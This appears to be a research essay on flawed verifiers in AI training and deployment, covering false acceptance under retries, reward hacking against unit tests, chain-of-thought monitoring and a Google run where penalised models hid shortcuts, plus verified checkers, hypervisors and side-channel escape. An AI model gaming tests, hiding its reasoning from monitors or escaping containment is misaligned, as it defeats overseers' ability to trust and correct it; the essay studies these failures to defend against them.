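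Checkers often reject some right answers. For example, a verifier rejects a correct program if the model can't find a proof. Suppose an answer is right with probability p, and the checker accepts right answers with probability s and wrong ones with probability f. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then (1−p)f / (sp + (1−p)f). With p = 10% and f = 1%, this share rises from about 8% to 15% as s falls from 100% to 50%. With a sound checker (f = 0), the share stays at zero, and a lower s only means that the model needs more tries.

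Retrying can also make the overall results worse, because the hardest problems get the most tries. Suppose a model faces 100 problems. On 50 of them it is right half the time, and on the other 50 it is never right. The checker again has f = 1%, and the model stops at the first answer the checker accepts. The expected results are:

| Tries allowed per problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
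|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0.75 | 3% |
| 10 | 49.5 | 5.3 | 10% |
| 300 | 49.5 | 48 | 49% |

Ten tries produce nearly twice as many right answers as one. Continuing to 300 adds almost none, and by then the checker has mistakenly accepted an answer to nearly every problem the model cannot solve.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern with real models on two sets of programming tasks, with unit tests as the checker. Once they counted the harm from wrong answers, the best number of tries was often below ten. Weaker models also produced more wrong programs that passed the tests, so f depended on the model as well as the checker. Stroebl and colleagues conclude that no amount of retrying lets a weak model match a single try by a sufficiently strong one on such tasks. Their models are now old, but the limit comes from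 the imperfect tests and would apply to newer models too.

### Training against a flawed checker

Developers also use checkers to train models, by rewarding answers that pass. This can make a model's wrong answers more likely to pass, because the training rewards any answer the checker accepts, whether or not it is right.

If the model with p = 10% and f = 1% makes 1,000 tries, the checker accepts 109 of them, of which 100 are right and 9 are wrong. If training then makes the model produce only answers like those 109, in the same proportions, it will be right 92% of the time, up from 10%. But the checker will accept every wrong answer the model still gives, so f will have risen from 1% to 100%, and the checker will no longer be able to find this model's mistakes.

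The outcome can be worse if a trick that fools the checker is easier to learn than the task. This can happen because one trick can work on every problem, while each problem may need a different solution. If training raised p, the share of answers that are correct, to 30% and f, the share of wrong answers that pass the checker, to 50%, the model would be three times as accurate as before, but 54% of the answers that passed would be wrong.

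OpenAI's *chain of thought monitoring* describes an agent that had to complete partly written programs so that all unit tests passed. During training, the agent found two ways to cheat that worked in nearly all of its training environments. *CoT Monitoring*, the paper on the same work, reports that agents found more complex and harder-to-detect tricks with more training.

AI agents can write code that overfits its tests in the same way. De Moura describes a 100,000-line C compiler that parallel agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000, and says it contains hard-coded values that satisfy its test suite. De Moura's conclusion that "a proof cannot be gamed" holds if the checker is sound and the specification is fixed, but a model can still exploit a weak specification, as Tan's models did when training rewarded them for meeting one.

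Developers can keep a second checker out of training and use it only to measure how often wrong answers pass the first. They can also study which rewards encourage cheating. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring how strongly different training pressures make a trait such as cheating more common.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If the report is right, f should be lower for these models. But a measured fall in cheating can also mean that a model has become better at hiding it.

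### Errors that slip through

People can often repair a mistake in a program after it causes trouble. They fix the code, add the missing condition to the specification and check everything again. StrongDM's approach makes sense if most errors can be repaired this way.

Some errors do damage before anyone notices them, and fixing the error later cannot undo that damage. De Moura's example is Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that survived two years of code review, exposed the private communications of millions of users, and cost the industry hundreds of millions of dollars.

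An advocate of output checking can reply that checks should be stricter where mistakes are harder to undo. An agent might need only a quick test before it edits a draft, but a formal proof before it deletes a database or sends money. Meijer (2026), in *Return of the Theorem*, would go further and let agents act only after a solver has shown that the action is safe. Such a proof protects people only from harms that the safety rules describe. The premise is therefore reasonable for drafts and for software that people can withdraw, but weak for secrets, physical harm and AI systems that could resist correction.

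### What the process can reveal

A model can give correct answers for the wrong reasons. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Every check of its results during training would have passed, and the fault would have appeared only when somebody moved the coin.

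Developers often try to catch such problems by reading a reasoning model's chain of thought. This is most useful for tasks without a formal specification, where the chain of thought may be the best evidence that the model took a shortcut. But it works only if training has not taught the model to leave things out of its written reasoning.

The best evidence for this concern comes from Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model. The model's use of terms related to cheating fell by 61%, and the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

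Features of the model's solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. As a rough illustration, if the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, the number it did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. Someone who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought the model was improving.

In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This supports Google's explanation that the penalty caused the change. Two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a frontier model.

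Besides the error that affected 8% of chains of thought, Redwood Research describes an earlier one at Anthropic that exposed far fewer, mostly near the end of training Opus 4.6. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that OpenAI also accidentally graded reasoning while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less informative, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says this evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

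### Which specification would have caught the fault?

Many pipeline proofs would have missed Google's mistake. Even perfect gradient code would have calculated the gradient of the wrong reward. Evidence of execution integrity would have shown that the declared training program ran, including its error. A check of the final answers would not have covered the reasoning.

The specification that Google needed is that the reward does not depend on the reasoning. Let R(x, c, y) be the reward for a prompt x, a chain of thought c and a final answer y. For every x and y, and for any two chains of thought c and c′,

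R(x, c, y) = R(x, c′, y)

If the grader makes random choices, both sides of the comparison have to use the same seed. Computer scientists call this kind of property noninterference. The penalty in Google's run violated it because two identical answers could get different rewards if only one chain of thought mentioned a shortcut.

This theorem can be easy to prove even if the grader is a large neural network, because nobody has to understand the grader's weights. The engineer only has to show that the program never passes c to the grader, directly or through some other value. A simple design would run the grader as a separate program that receives only x and y.

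The theorem has to cover the code that separates the reasoning c from the answer y. Training software usually finds the end of the reasoning by looking for a marker in the text, and a mistake there could make part of c count as y. A developer who wants to penalize very long reasoning would also need a weaker version of the theorem, in which the reward may depend on the length of c but on nothing else about c. Rewarding only the answers might still change what the model writes in its reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

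A test could have caught the larger Anthropic error without a proof. An engineer could replace the reasoning in some training examples with unrelated text and check whether the reward changes. If 8% of examples have the fault and every such replacement changes the reward, a test of 50 random examples would miss the fault with probability 0.92^50, or about 1.5%. But if only 0.1% of examples have the fault, the same test would miss it about 95% of the time. A proof would also cover rare faults, including one that appears only near the end of training.

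OpenAI used a new automated system to find its mistakes, but only after it had released the affected models. Its case shows that a developer can know exactly which property it wants, require that property by policy, and still violate the policy for several generations of models. This is a gap between specification and implementation, the kind of problem that formal verification handles best.

### Will proofs about the pipeline come too late?

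Predictions about the effort that proofs require have quickly become outdated. In February 2026, de Moura wrote that AI could not yet prove the 100,000-line C compiler correct. By October, Claude had written 180 million lines of proof about existing libraries. Proofs for much of the ordinary software in a machine-learning pipeline may therefore be available within a few years, though closed GPU software and the lack of a specification for training recipes will remain obstacles.

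Dougherty's pessimism is better supported for the trained network itself. Faster proof search does not provide a definition of serious harm or a short explanation of why a deep network's errors stay small. Tegmark is also concerned about time, because he thinks people are closer to building superintelligence than to controlling it. ARIA also moved its programme towards the correctness of AI outputs after AI advanced faster than ARIA had expected.

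The premise is about the whole pipeline, but developers can benefit from a proof about one part of it. The noninterference theorem concerns a small amount of code, and proving it would have prevented a fault that several companies had. The time needed to verify the rest of the pipeline is not a reason to delay that proof.

### Verified parts around an unverified model

Developers can combine the two approaches by leaving the model unverified and proving properties of the software around it. The model proposes an answer or an action, and a verified checker decides whether to accept it. Much of this already exists for mathematics. In an October interview, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), de Moura says that two of Lean's checkers are now verified and a third is coming soon.

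A checker is useless if the model can get around it. An agent with access to the server might alter the checker's files or send its answer directly to the user, so the checker has to run where the model cannot reach it. One option is a hypervisor, the software that divides a computer into separate virtual machines. The model could run in one virtual machine and the checker in another, with a single narrow channel between them. Dougherty's newsletter reports that the company BlueRock has released the specifications and proofs for NOVA, a small verified hypervisor.

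The inference software needs its own proofs, of the kind that the Keystone project is working on, and the training code can have the noninterference property. A complete design might contain these parts:

| Part | What engineers would prove | What this would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Output checker | It accepts only outputs that meet the specification | A wrong output passing the check |
| Hypervisor | The model's virtual machine can use only the memory and channels it has permission to use | The model bypassing or changing the checker |
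| Inference software | Each request uses the declared weights and only its own user's data | Data leaks and substituted weights |
| Reward code | The reward does not depend on the chain of thought | Direct pressure on the model to hide its reasoning |
| Trained model | Nothing | Nothing |

Suppose such a system manages a company's payments. The model reads invoices and proposes transfers. The checker allows a transfer only if it goes to an approved supplier, matches an unpaid invoice and keeps the day's total below a limit. If a criminal hides instructions to the model in an invoice, the model may propose a transfer to the criminal's account, but the checker will reject it. But if the criminal is already an approved supplier and sends a false invoice, the payment will go through. The company still needs people or other AI systems to look for fraud, and a chain of thought that mentions something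 odd about the invoice could help them.

De Moura argues that verified parts are easier to combine than tested ones, because two components that meet a shared specification will work together. This requires the specifications to match where the parts meet, and even matching specifications may omit physical effects. A model in a verified box could leak information by varying its response time or the computer's power use. Dougherty thinks a superintelligent system could probably escape through channels like these, but supports the approach because it could hold less capable systems and slow down stronger ones.

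De Moura also wants the checker to be open source and independent of the company that supplies the model, since a company that provides both has a conflict of interest. Even with AI writing the proofs, engineers will not be able to verify every component at once. Dougherty suggests using automated security audits to find the parts where a proof would help most. The checker is a natural place to start because a flaw in it could affect every output it accepts.
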